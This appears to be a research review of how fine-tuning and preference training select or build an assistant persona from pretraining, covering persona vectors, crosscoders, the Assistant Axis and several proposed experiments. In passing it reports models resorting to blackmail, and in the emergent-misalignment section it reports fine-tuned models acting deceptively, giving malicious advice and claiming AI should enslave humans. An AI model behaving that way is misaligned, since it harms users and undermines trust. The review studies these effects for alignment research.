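The early and ordinary models hardly differed at the end of pretraining. The early model chose risky actions in the dilemmas only 2.8 points less often than the ordinary one. On the constitution scenarios, the early model scored 52.1% and the ordinary one 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers call this step persona binding, meaning that tuning attaches the assistant to the character from pretraining.

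Binding depended on the tuning data. The researchers prepared a second tuning set with the same requests but the original answers from the public datasets, which don't express the planted character. They compared how much the early and ordinary models gained from switching to answers that match the character. On the dilemmas, the early model gained far more, and it had an advantage only with the matching answers. The constitution scores and resistance to jailbreaks depended much less on whether the answers matched.

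This is roughly what selection predicts. Suppose a base model answers partly as the planted speaker and partly as the other speakers it has learned, and tuning then gives the planted speaker nearly all the probability. That speaker's advantage would be 18.2 points, and a gap of 2.8 points before tuning would mean that it started with about 15% of the probability. The original answers could have come from many helpful characters, so they would do little to single out this one.

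This calculation is rough, because the test prompts changed after tuning and so did the ordinary model. But it suggests a test that takes little compute and can use the checkpoints the researchers have released. They tested the base models on plain text. If the character is already in the base model, putting a few of its comments before each dilemma should produce most of the 18-point advantage without changing any weights. If the advantage stayed near 3 points, tuning would have to be doing more than selecting an existing character.

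The paper concludes that post-training determines which persona the assistant takes on but can't add values that the model didn't learn in pretraining. The second half of this claim is too strong, because switching to the matching answers also improved the ordinary model on all three kinds of test, and the researchers tried only one method of tuning. More examples, or preference fine-tuning, might have taught the ordinary model the rest.

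### Is the model following a label?

Besides sharing a set of values, the comments and the tuned answers both follow the same "assistant" token, cite numbered articles, and were written by the same model. A model could learn to associate these features with certain opinions, and tuning could then teach it to produce that kind of text all the time. The result would look like selection of a character, even though the model would only be relying on that association.

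The "assistant" token alone doesn't seem to be the label, because tuning with a standard chat format instead made little difference. The researchers also tested the tuned models with the chat format replaced by five plain exchanges on neutral facts, such as the capital of France. All five models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, but the early model kept its lead in the dilemmas and the constitution scenarios.

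In a further check, the researchers removed every tuning example that cited a particular article, tuned the model on the rest, and then gave it requests to which that article applied. Averaged over five articles, the early model still cited the missing article at 21% of the usual rate. The ordinary model never did, because it had never seen the article. Some of the speaker's habits therefore carried over from pretraining without help from the tuning examples. If tuning had fully selected the speaker, though, we would expect a figure much closer to 100%. A numbered citation is also one of the features that could itself act as a label.

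In the 1.7B models, summaries of the documents and third-person comments both left constitution scores close to the ordinary model's. Extra text from a capable model is therefore not enough, and writing comments in the first person seems to matter. However, third-person comments also resemble the tuned answers less, so they should fail under the label explanation too.

Practice alone could also explain the gap, since the early model had already trained on 2.7 billion tokens of comments resembling the tuned answers. But the late model had similar practice more recently and improved little on the dilemmas.

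Three controls would separate a character from a label:

1. **Change the style but keep the values.** Have people or a different model rewrite the tuning answers without citations, leaving every recommendation the same. Selection predicts that most of the advantage will survive. If the model was following a label, most of it should disappear.
2. **Keep the style but remove the values.** Tune on answers that have the citations and the original writer's phrasing but deal only with matters such as arithmetic and spelling. A label would be enough to bring back the speaker's values. Selection predicts a weaker effect, because these answers say little about what the speaker cares about.
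3. **Set the two against each other.** Plant two speakers with opposite values, each with its own special token. Then tune the model on answers that express some of the first speaker's values but follow the second speaker's token. On values that the answers don't mention, selection by character predicts that the model will agree with the first speaker, and a label predicts that it will agree with the second.

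The third control is the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite results. The same logic applies to the broader question of whether training a model on one trait also produces another that was only described in its pretraining data.

### Traits that appear only in documents

Suppose pretraining documents say that an assistant has traits P and Q, and tuning rewards P with examples that show only P. If the tuned model also displays Q, it must have got Q from somewhere other than the tuning examples, and the documents are the obvious candidate.

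Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, hoping to give it such a detailed picture of Claude's character that tuning on some of the traits would bring out all of them. Models that remembered the constitution better also gave more fitting answers to open questions and resorted to blackmail less often, so they had done more than memorise it. But all the documents described one consistent character. Without a comparison set that paired the traits differently, it's hard to tell whether the model inferred the other traits from the tuned ones or learned them directly from the documents. Li and colleagues found that identical tuning can lead to different values after training on different documents, but this leaves a similar question open.

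Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. This gap fits the idea of incomplete binding, since the models had learned a good deal about Claude without fully applying it to themselves. Adding tuning examples that followed the constitution didn't close the gap, which was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

The experiment closest to the P-and-Q design uses a name as Q. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, invented or borrowed three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of their replies. They then put sample replies in one chatbot's manner into the prompt, as if GPT-4o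 had written them, and asked the model its name.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin more often after seeing replies in German, which requires connecting a habit in the prompt with a fact from training. It did much worse with the other two personas. It called itself Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's style of reply, the opposite of what Bayes' rule predicts. It described the behaviour correctly more often than it gave the right name.

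In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in rounds on answers with an increasing share of words that begin with vowels. The version that had first been trained on the descriptions ended up using more such words than a control version that hadn't. Training on descriptions of a character therefore made it easier to train the model to behave like that character. But GPT-4o was already an assistant, and this training was supervised. A name is also a weak choice for Q, because it conveys little about character.

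### The missing experiment

A better design would cross the documents with the tuning. P and Q should be traits that don't already go together in ordinary text. Let P be asking a question before giving advice, and let Q be recommending that people repair broken things instead of replacing them. The experimenters write three sets of documents about a large family of AI assistants from one fictional company:

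- **Linked:** 90% of the assistants that ask first recommend repair, and 90% of those that don't ask first recommend replacement.
- **Reversed:** 90% of the assistants that ask first recommend replacement, and 90% of the others recommend repair.
- **Unlinked:** half of each group recommends repair.

In all three sets, half of the assistants ask first and half recommend repair. The model therefore reads equally often about each trait, and only the pairing differs. The documents should describe the assistants without showing any of their conversations, so that the model can't copy an answer. The experiment would then run as follows:

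1. Train copies of one base model on each set, with at least three random seeds.
2. Before tuning, describe an assistant that asks first and have each copy predict what it would say about a broken kettle. If the three groups of models don't differ here, they haven't learned the link and the experiment can't continue.
3. Give every copy the same light supervised fine-tuning, which shows neither trait but teaches the model that the fictional company made it.
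4. Collect pairs of responses in which people, following a guideline, prefer the one that asks a question first. Leave out anything about broken objects. Run DPO on exactly the same pairs for every copy.
5. Ask 1,000 questions about broken objects and count how often each model recommends repair, before and after DPO.

The tuning examples are identical in all three groups, so no label in them can explain why one model starts recommending repair and another replacement. This removes the main doubt about *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and would also supply a test with preference fine-tuning, which that study lacks.

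Conditioning over speakers gives an exact prediction. If DPO raises the rate of asking first from 50% to 95%, the rate of recommending repair should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, in the linked group and 14% in the reversed group. Partway through, when the models ask first 75% of the time, the rates should be 70% and 30%. A researcher can therefore test the prediction during tuning as well as at the end.

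Persona selection predicts the same directions but not the size of the change. Conditioning over responses predicts no change, because the reward never favours either recommendation. Superficial alignment also predicts no change, since asking first could count as style but recommending a repair is content. The strong form of new learning predicts that the documents won't matter. A model that learns to ask questions might become a little more cautious about spending money, but it should do so equally in all three groups. Elicitation concerns abilities, so it is compatible with any of these results.

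The table illustrates these predictions with invented numbers. The row for conditioning over speakers follows from the invented 90% and 95% above. Every model starts at 50%.

| Account | Recommends repair: linked | Reversed | Unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Conditioning over speakers | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| Conditioning over responses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Superficial alignment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
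| New learning | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Elicitation | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

With 1,000 questions, chance variation in the questions adds a standard error of only about 1.6 points to each rate. Differences between training runs are likely to be larger, so it is important to use several seeds. Another group of copies should go through DPO on the same pairs with the preference reversed, so that they learn not to ask first. If the models infer character, whichever of the linked and reversed groups had the higher rate before should now have the lower one.

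A positive result could also mean that the model learned only that questions and repairs go together as topics, without linking them to a single character. A fourth set of documents could test this by putting both traits in the same text but giving them to different people, such as an assistant that asks questions and a customer who likes to mend things. If this set had as strong an effect as the linked set, an association between topics would explain the result.

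If the models had passed the check in step 2, a negative result would be strong evidence against persona selection and conditioning over speakers. It would be weaker evidence if the model were small. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the 1.7B models barely differed in the dilemmas, so testing only that size would have missed the effect at 3B. Documents added late in pretraining might also have too little effect, in which case the links would have to be in the text from the start.

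### Models that have never read about AI assistants

Instead of planting a persona, researchers can look for a base model that never learned a chatbot persona, such as one trained only on text from before the First World War. That text contains no articles about chatbots or transcripts of their conversations, but it does include a few stories about mechanical men and many helpful secretaries, tutors and servants.

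Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They found a way to tune it without showing it modern answers. In their two main sets of examples, one of 1,000 and one of 287,860, each answer may use only words from a passage of the period, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". In a few longer dialogues, the assistant's lines are verbatim speeches from the British Parliament of the 1850s and 1860s.

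This helps separate what tuning adds from what a modern base model already contains. Luo and colleagues point out that ordinary tuning data would bring back modern language and attitudes, as would reinforcement learning on a modern AI model's judgements. Their method doesn't exclude all modern influence, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the smaller set and a language model helped choose which answers to keep. Luo and colleagues tested the model's general abilities and whether it had picked up facts from after 1913, but not its character.

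To test persona selection, researchers could tune TypewriterLM and a modern base model on the same preference pairs, all on subjects that a reader in 1913 would understand, such as cooking, letters and arithmetic. The pairs would reward clear and helpful answers without hinting that the speaker is a machine. Researchers could then ask both models about their childhood. Persona selection predicts that the modern model will often say it is an AI, because such answers usually come from AIs in recent text. TypewriterLM should take the role of a helpful person and invent a childhood. Researchers could also use a second set of pairs to reward each model for saying that it is a machine, and count how many pairs it needs to learn this. Persona selection and conditioning over speakers both predict that TypewriterLM will need more pairs.

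A difference in that direction would be weak evidence because TypewriterLM is a less capable model. It answers 43.3% of the questions correctly on a test of easy school science, compared with 77.4% for the modern Qwen3-4B, and a weaker model may need more examples to learn any trait. A fair comparison requires a second model of the same size trained on 54 billion tokens of modern text, and a control trait that is equally familiar in both periods, such as answering in rhyme. If TypewriterLM also needed three times as many examples to learn to rhyme, the difference could be explained without the absence of chatbots from its training text.

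Models with more recent cutoffs would make a closer match. Luo and colleagues cite several series, made for research on financial forecasting, in which each model was trained only on text up to a given year between 2000 and 2024. The largest have 4 billion parameters. Neighbouring models in a series differ mainly in the text written between their cutoffs. Because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers could tune the 2021 and 2024 models on the same pairs and plot the log-odds of each assistant trait against the number of examples. Conditioning over speakers predicts parallel lines, with the 2024 model starting higher. If the lines were parallel but started at the same height, two years of chatbot text would not have made the assistant a more familiar character.

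## Do the same internal features drive behaviour before and after tuning?

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so researchers also compare the activity inside a model before and after tuning. If tuning reuses what pretraining built, the features behind the assistant's behaviour should already exist in the base model, whereas some should be missing if tuning builds something new. Most comparisons have found far more reused features than new ones, but the available tools also detect reused features more easily.

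### Finding features and changing them

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions in that space.

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. A researcher collects responses that show a trait, such as rudeness, and responses that show its opposite, and then calculates

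direction = mean activation over rude responses − mean activation over polite responses

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a character trait. To test whether the vector affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and check whether the model shows the trait more often.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

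A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, and the researcher doesn't have to name a trait beforehand. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature to work out what it stands for. A crosscoder does the same for two checkpoints together:

base activation ≈ f₁ × b₁ + f₂ × b₂ + …

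tuned activation ≈ f₁ × t₁ + f₂ × t₂ + …

For a given text, each feature has a single strength, f, but separate directions in the base model (b) and the tuned model (t). If the length of b is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model.

### What each account predicts about features

Elicitation and persona selection both predict that the assistant relies mainly on features learned in pretraining. Under elicitation, these are features for abilities. Under persona selection, they are features for characters in stories, though this account allows for a few new features, such as one for a tool's syntax. Conditioning over speakers also predicts that a prompt describing a helpful speaker will shift the same features as tuning does. The strong form of superficial alignment predicts that tuning will change only features for style and format.

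If the strong form of new learning is right, removing the features that exist only in the tuned model should remove most of the assistant's behaviour.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, May 2026) reported when persona vectors first appear, using 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

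Base models don't follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a man called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him. In one description Alex sets out to hurt people, and in another he helps them. A typical sentence starts with Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers calculated the persona vector from the activations for those that were coherent and showed the intended trait.

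The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 12 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect at about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished Olmo 3 Instruct, although vectors from later checkpoints worked better. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of new learning, at least for these traits, because we would have no reason to expect new features built during post-training to line up with the old ones.

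However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which puts them about 73 degrees apart. That is still far more similar than random directions would be. An early vector may affect behaviour through the component it shares with the late one, or it may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

There is some evidence that different internal directions can produce the same behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from dialogues and short stories as well as from the descriptions of Alex. The vectors from the three formats had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other, yet each one raised evil scores in the other two formats, and the increase was statistically significant in five of the six combinations. The effects were moderate. The base model's continuations scored 1.6 out of 100 for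 evil without steering, and the vector from the descriptions of Alex added an average of 12.8 points.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Most results were similar, but vectors for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the about 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. A finished model therefore does not always reuse early directions, even for the same trait.

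### A drop at the preference stage

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the pretraining vectors to the checkpoints after each stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell mainly during DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

This is surprising because DPO hardly changed Olmo 3 Instruct's safety score. But a safety test measures what the model does when nobody interferes with its activations, whereas steering tests how easily such interference changes its behaviour. DPO may have made the model more resistant to steering without much changing its ordinary answers.

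Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop to preference signals against harmful content. That may be right, but most of Olmo 3's preference pairs trained the model to prefer a strong model's answer to a weak one's. This training could make a model harder to steer away from good answers in general. Steering the same checkpoints towards harmless faults, such as vagueness or repetition, would show whether the effect is specific to harm.

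These experiments also don't test persona selection's claim that the Assistant itself is made from characters in pretraining. A base model has learned about evil characters, so it isn't surprising that the assistant can still represent them. Testing the claim requires a direction that represents the Assistant.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each tuned model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and again as itself. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

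The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end, but nearer the middle on the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other roles.

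Steering the models along this axis changed their behaviour. Models pushed away from the Assistant more often claimed to be the character in the prompt. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made them much less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of superficial alignment, because pushing Llama and Gemma towards the Assistant changed the substance of their advice. While playing a character, Llama was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It recommended vandalism without steering and boycotts when steered towards the Assistant. The axis also has a lot to do with style, since pushing the two models far enough away from the Assistant made them write mystical, poetic prose.

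In one of two tests on base models, Lu and colleagues ran the tuned Gemma's answers through the base version and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical to those in the tuned model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were given the same text. Answers written as a ghost differ from answers written as a consultant in vocabulary and subject matter, and any good language model could detect the difference. The result shows that the base model can distinguish the characters, but not that it would use the same directions to write as them.

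The other test addresses this problem by taking the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base versions as they complete phrases such as "My job is to". As the steering grew stronger, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The base models also described themselves more often as friendly and kind.

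The direction that separates the Assistant from other characters also favours helpful people in a model with no assistant training, which supports persona selection. Elicitation in its usual form makes no prediction about this. The result is also some evidence against the worry that recent base models learned the Assistant from chatbot transcripts on the web. If those transcripts were the main source, we would expect steering to produce AI assistants, but it mostly produced helpful humans. Lu and colleagues conclude that the association with being an AI comes later, in post-training.

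The axis accounts for only part of the variation in the model's activations. On ordinary chat responses, all the role directions together explained 19% to 34% of that variation, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar. The tuned models had also gone through all of post-training, so the study can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference fine-tuning moved the Assistant to its place on the axis.

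### Features that exist only after tuning

Persona vectors can't reveal features that nobody thought to look for, so researchers also compare whole dictionaries of features, for example by training a sparse autoencoder on a base model and applying it to the tuned version. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that the autoencoder usually reconstructs the tuned model's activations well, which suggests that most features remain after tuning. But an autoencoder trained on the base model has no entries for features that tuning created. If a new feature is active on only a few tokens, the average reconstruction error can stay low even if that feature determines whether the model refuses a request.

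A crosscoder can find new features because it learns from both models, and early results suggested there were many. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most were artefacts of crosscoder training.

They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard method adds a penalty to keep the number of active features low. For each feature, the penalty is

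strength × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

This labelled 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model, but the penalty can produce such labels falsely in two ways:

- **Shrinkage.** If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can push the base direction to zero length, even though the concept is still there.
- **Splitting.** Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. Storing it as a single shared feature costs 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Storing it as one feature for the base model and another for the chat model costs 1 + 1 = 2 as well, so the crosscoder has no reason to prefer the shared feature.

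To check for these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature helped rebuild the base model's activations. They found that 2,132 of the 3,176 features (67%) were wrongly labelled chat-only. They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features directly, without penalising length, so splitting a concept uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one. This version found 134 chat-only features, about 0.2% of the dictionary, and only one was wrongly labelled.

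The method gave similarly low counts for two Llama models. It found no new features in a small reasoning model after a long period of further reinforcement learning, whereas the standard method reported 59, nearly all of them false.

The 0.2% figure depends on how chat-only features are defined. Here, a feature counts as chat-only if its vector in the base model is less than a fifth as long as in the chat model. When Minder and colleagues instead classified features by how much they helped to reconstruct each model's activations, they found between 301 chat-specific features with a strict threshold and 2,035 with a loose one.

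A small share of features can also have a large effect. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat model's version of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features, about 2% of the dictionary, halved the divergence over the first few tokens of a response. Adding the next 1,588 reduced it by only 6%.

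Many of the chat-only features concern the assistant's conduct. Some respond to different kinds of harmful request, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The strong form of superficial alignment is right only if all these features count as style and format, which seems doubtful for a feature that detects false statements. Persona selection fits better, since these features are about how the Assistant should treat a user, but it doesn't explain why the base model didn't already have them for the characters it can portray.

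The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activity that it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about that difference as the features did. Minder and colleagues add that their method can't determine whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one that has started to respond to different text.

### Inside the preference stage

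The chat version of Gemma had been through all of post-training, so these results don't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues did isolate it in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-2, an early and much smaller model. They found neurons that push the model towards toxic words, then used DPO to make it less toxic. DPO left these neurons almost unchanged, but shifted the model's activations so that they triggered the neurons less. The researchers could bring the toxicity back by reversing this effect.

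Yang and colleagues later revised this explanation by studying individual neurons. They found that reduced activity in the toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of the improvement, and that most of it came from small changes spread across many other neurons. Under both explanations, DPO leaves the model able to produce toxic text but changes how often it does so, which would explain why a little further training can reverse the effect. But avoiding toxic words is a simple behaviour, and a model as small as GPT-2 may not represent any character in enough detail for DPO to select one.

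In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed a more complex behaviour through both stages, but they measured the models' answers rather than their internal features. They started with base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3 3B on conversations between users and GPT-3.5, its rate of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on a different dataset, which contained mostly supportive answers, its answers became more supportive of immigration.

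They then used two popular datasets to apply three methods of preference fine-tuning: reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, DPO, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage rarely changes the values that supervised fine-tuning set. That conclusion is a little too strong for their figures, because support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with reinforcement learning and by 27 with SimPO, though most other changes were much smaller.

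Most of this stability comes from the data, because the chosen and rejected answers in the popular datasets usually take the same position and differ in length or tone. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made a new dataset in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When they used DPO to favour the supportive answers on immigration, the rate of support rose by 53 points. When they favoured the opposing answers, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. Reinforcement learning changed the rate by 2 points at most.

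Preference fine-tuning can change a model's values if the preferences are about values. If a study finds little change at this stage, the preference pairs may simply have contained little information about the trait, in which case conditioning over speakers would also predict little change. In reinforcement learning, a larger β kept the model closer to its starting point, as the reweighting formula predicts, but in DPO it produced more change, the opposite of what should happen at the optimum. The DPO runs had probably not reached the optimum, so their results can't be used to judge the formula.

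These findings are compatible with the drop in steering effects that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found at the DPO stage. A model can keep its opinions on immigration while becoming harder to steer towards cruelty, though nobody has yet measured both in the same model.

### Why similar features don't settle the question

Finding the same features before and after tuning doesn't rule out new learning, because tuning can produce a new behaviour by connecting existing features. Suppose a base model has one feature for dangerous requests and another for apologies, but nothing connects them. If tuning added a connection that made the model refuse dangerous requests, a crosscoder could still show no new features. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on whether "mechanism" means the features or the connections between them.

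The first crosscoder trained by Minder and colleagues produced 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active on different texts. The base and chat models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

The tools are also biased towards shared features. A crosscoder with a limited number of slots keeps whichever features reduce its total error most. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared feature reducing the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it will displace a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0. When they gave each model its own slots, the crosscoder found more chat-only features, but the extra ones were mostly artefacts.

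Persona vectors have a similar bias because researchers choose the traits. Evil, rudeness and humour are common in stories, so they were likely present in the base model. A trait specific to assistants, such as admitting to having no memory of earlier conversations, would be a harder test.

Some measurements are also too easy to reveal a difference between base and tuned models. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside an urn. A simple classifier could tell emotional scenes from neutral ones with 100% accuracy from the activations of both the base and tuned versions of three models. This shows that the information is present before tuning, but a perfect score for both versions can't show whether tuning changed how the models represent it.

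Researchers often study tuning with models they have trained on one narrow subject, and this can mislead in the other direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models and compared each one's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The difference often revealed the training subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary".

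Removing this difference made the models worse on their training subject but better on unrelated text, so the researchers suspect overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly prevented it. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for assistants, which are trained more broadly. A large internal change in a narrowly trained model could result from a repetitive dataset and have little to do with how tuning normally works.

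### Transplanting activations between checkpoints

A better test changes the features and measures what happens to the behaviour. Minder and colleagues' experiment with added features is an example, but it relied on the chat model's later layers, so it can't show whether the base model's own later layers could have used those features.

Putting the tuned model's activations into the earlier model would show this. Suppose a supervised checkpoint refuses 40% of a set of borderline requests, and the same model after DPO refuses 80%. A researcher gives both models the same text. At one layer of the supervised checkpoint, the researcher replaces the part of the activation that lies along a pretraining persona vector with the corresponding part from the DPO checkpoint. If the refusal rate rises to 70%, the transplant has recovered this share of the difference:

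(70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 75%

All the later layers come from the supervised checkpoint, so whatever turns this feature into a refusal must have existed before DPO. If the transplant worked only with the DPO model's later layers, DPO would have changed how the model uses the feature.

The researcher should also put the feature's value from the supervised checkpoint into the DPO model. If refusals stay at 80%, the DPO model doesn't need this feature to produce them. As a control, the researcher could make a change of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance might make a model refuse more often or stop making sense.

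A successful transplant doesn't show how the DPO model came to activate the feature, because tuning could have added new computation in the early layers that activates an old feature in a later one. Repeating the transplant at each layer would help to locate the change. If a transplant at an early layer recovers little of the difference and one at a middle layer recovers most of it, the layers in between are where to look for new computation.

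The test works best on neighbouring checkpoints, because their activations have similar scales. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model than in its base, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to rescale their steering for each checkpoint. Researchers could run the test on the public checkpoints of Zephyr 7B or Olmo 3 without training anything.

### Blocking a direction during tuning

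Transplants show what a finished model uses. To find out whether tuning needs an existing feature in order to teach a behaviour, researchers can make that feature unavailable while the model trains. If v is a persona vector scaled to length 1, they replace every activation h at the chosen layers with

h − (h · v) × v

This removes the activation's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Chen and colleagues have already used persona vectors to control how a model's traits change during fine-tuning, so the technique is practical. Here, the aim would be to measure how much harder the behaviour becomes to learn.

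Suppose DPO normally needs 1,000 preference pairs to make a model reliably correct a user's false statements. The researchers repeat the training with different directions blocked, and count the pairs needed each time:

- **Character.** They block directions for honest and careful speakers, taken from the base model. Persona selection predicts that the model will need many more pairs.
- **Style.** They block directions for politeness, layout and stock phrases. The strong form of superficial alignment predicts that this will cause the greatest delay.
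- **Random.** They block the same number of random directions, which shows how much delay comes from the interference itself.

The strong form of new learning predicts that blocking the base model's directions will make little difference, because tuning creates new ones. Elicitation predicts that blocking the features the base model uses to recognise a false statement will cause a long delay.

Blocking a single direction probably won't be enough. The three vectors for evil in Olmo 3 pointed in quite different directions, and each could produce the behaviour, so a model could still produce it through a related direction. Researchers would need to block a group of related directions and check with a classifier that the trait no longer shows up in the activations. Even then, a short delay could mean either that tuning normally builds something new, or that it normally uses the old feature but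 can quickly replace it. Transplanting activations from a model trained without the block would help to decide, because it would show whether ordinary tuning had relied on the old feature.

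## Does training one trait change others as they go together in people?

If a tuned model reuses what it learned about characters, it should also reuse what it learned about which traits go together. In ordinary text, someone who boasts about cheating at cards is more likely than most people to cheat on taxes. Training a model to boast about cheating at cards might therefore also make it more likely to cheat on taxes, even if no training example mentions tax.

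*The Persona Selection Model* turns this idea into a rule for predicting the effects of tuning. The rule predicts that each training example will make the assistant more like, in general, the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

The strong form of superficial alignment predicts that only style will spread. A model trained to give curt answers about plumbing might also become curt about poetry, but its opinion of the poems shouldn't change. Under elicitation, abilities can spread, but character needn't change with them. For example, practice on one kind of proof may make a model more reliable on another.

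### Insecure code and old bird names

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. According to the paper's summary (quoted in Willison, 2025), the models then responded to prompts unrelated to code by claiming that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model, both of which were already assistants. Researchers now call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

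In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if they had been asked in the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether preference fine-tuning spreads traits in the same way.

The bird names experiment is a problem for superficial alignment because the number of states is a matter of fact, even if using an old name could count as style. It is weaker evidence about character, because the model may have inferred only the date of the text it was continuing. That would fit conditioning over speakers and their circumstances without involving anyone's personality. The insecure code experiment tests character more directly, since the change spread from how the model wrote code to the values it stated.

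Another result from the bird-name work is harder to explain without characters. Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. If good behaviour spread from one situation to the next, the model should have stayed good. The malice probably came from what the model had learned about the films in pretraining. However, the Terminator is famous and has a much more detailed history than an AI assistant does.

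### Other explanations for the spread

Marks and colleagues also cite a variation on the insecure-code experiment in which researchers kept the same answers but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The persona-selection rule explains this well, because someone who adds flawed code without being asked may be malicious, while someone who provides it on request is being helpful.

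But changing the prompt also makes the answers less surprising. An assistant that would already write insecure code when asked has less to learn from these examples, so training may change it less in every respect. Researchers could control for this by adding up the loss during training, as Donoway and colleagues do, and using more examples in which the user asks for insecure code until the totals match. If the model still stayed harmless, the meaning of the request would be the better explanation.

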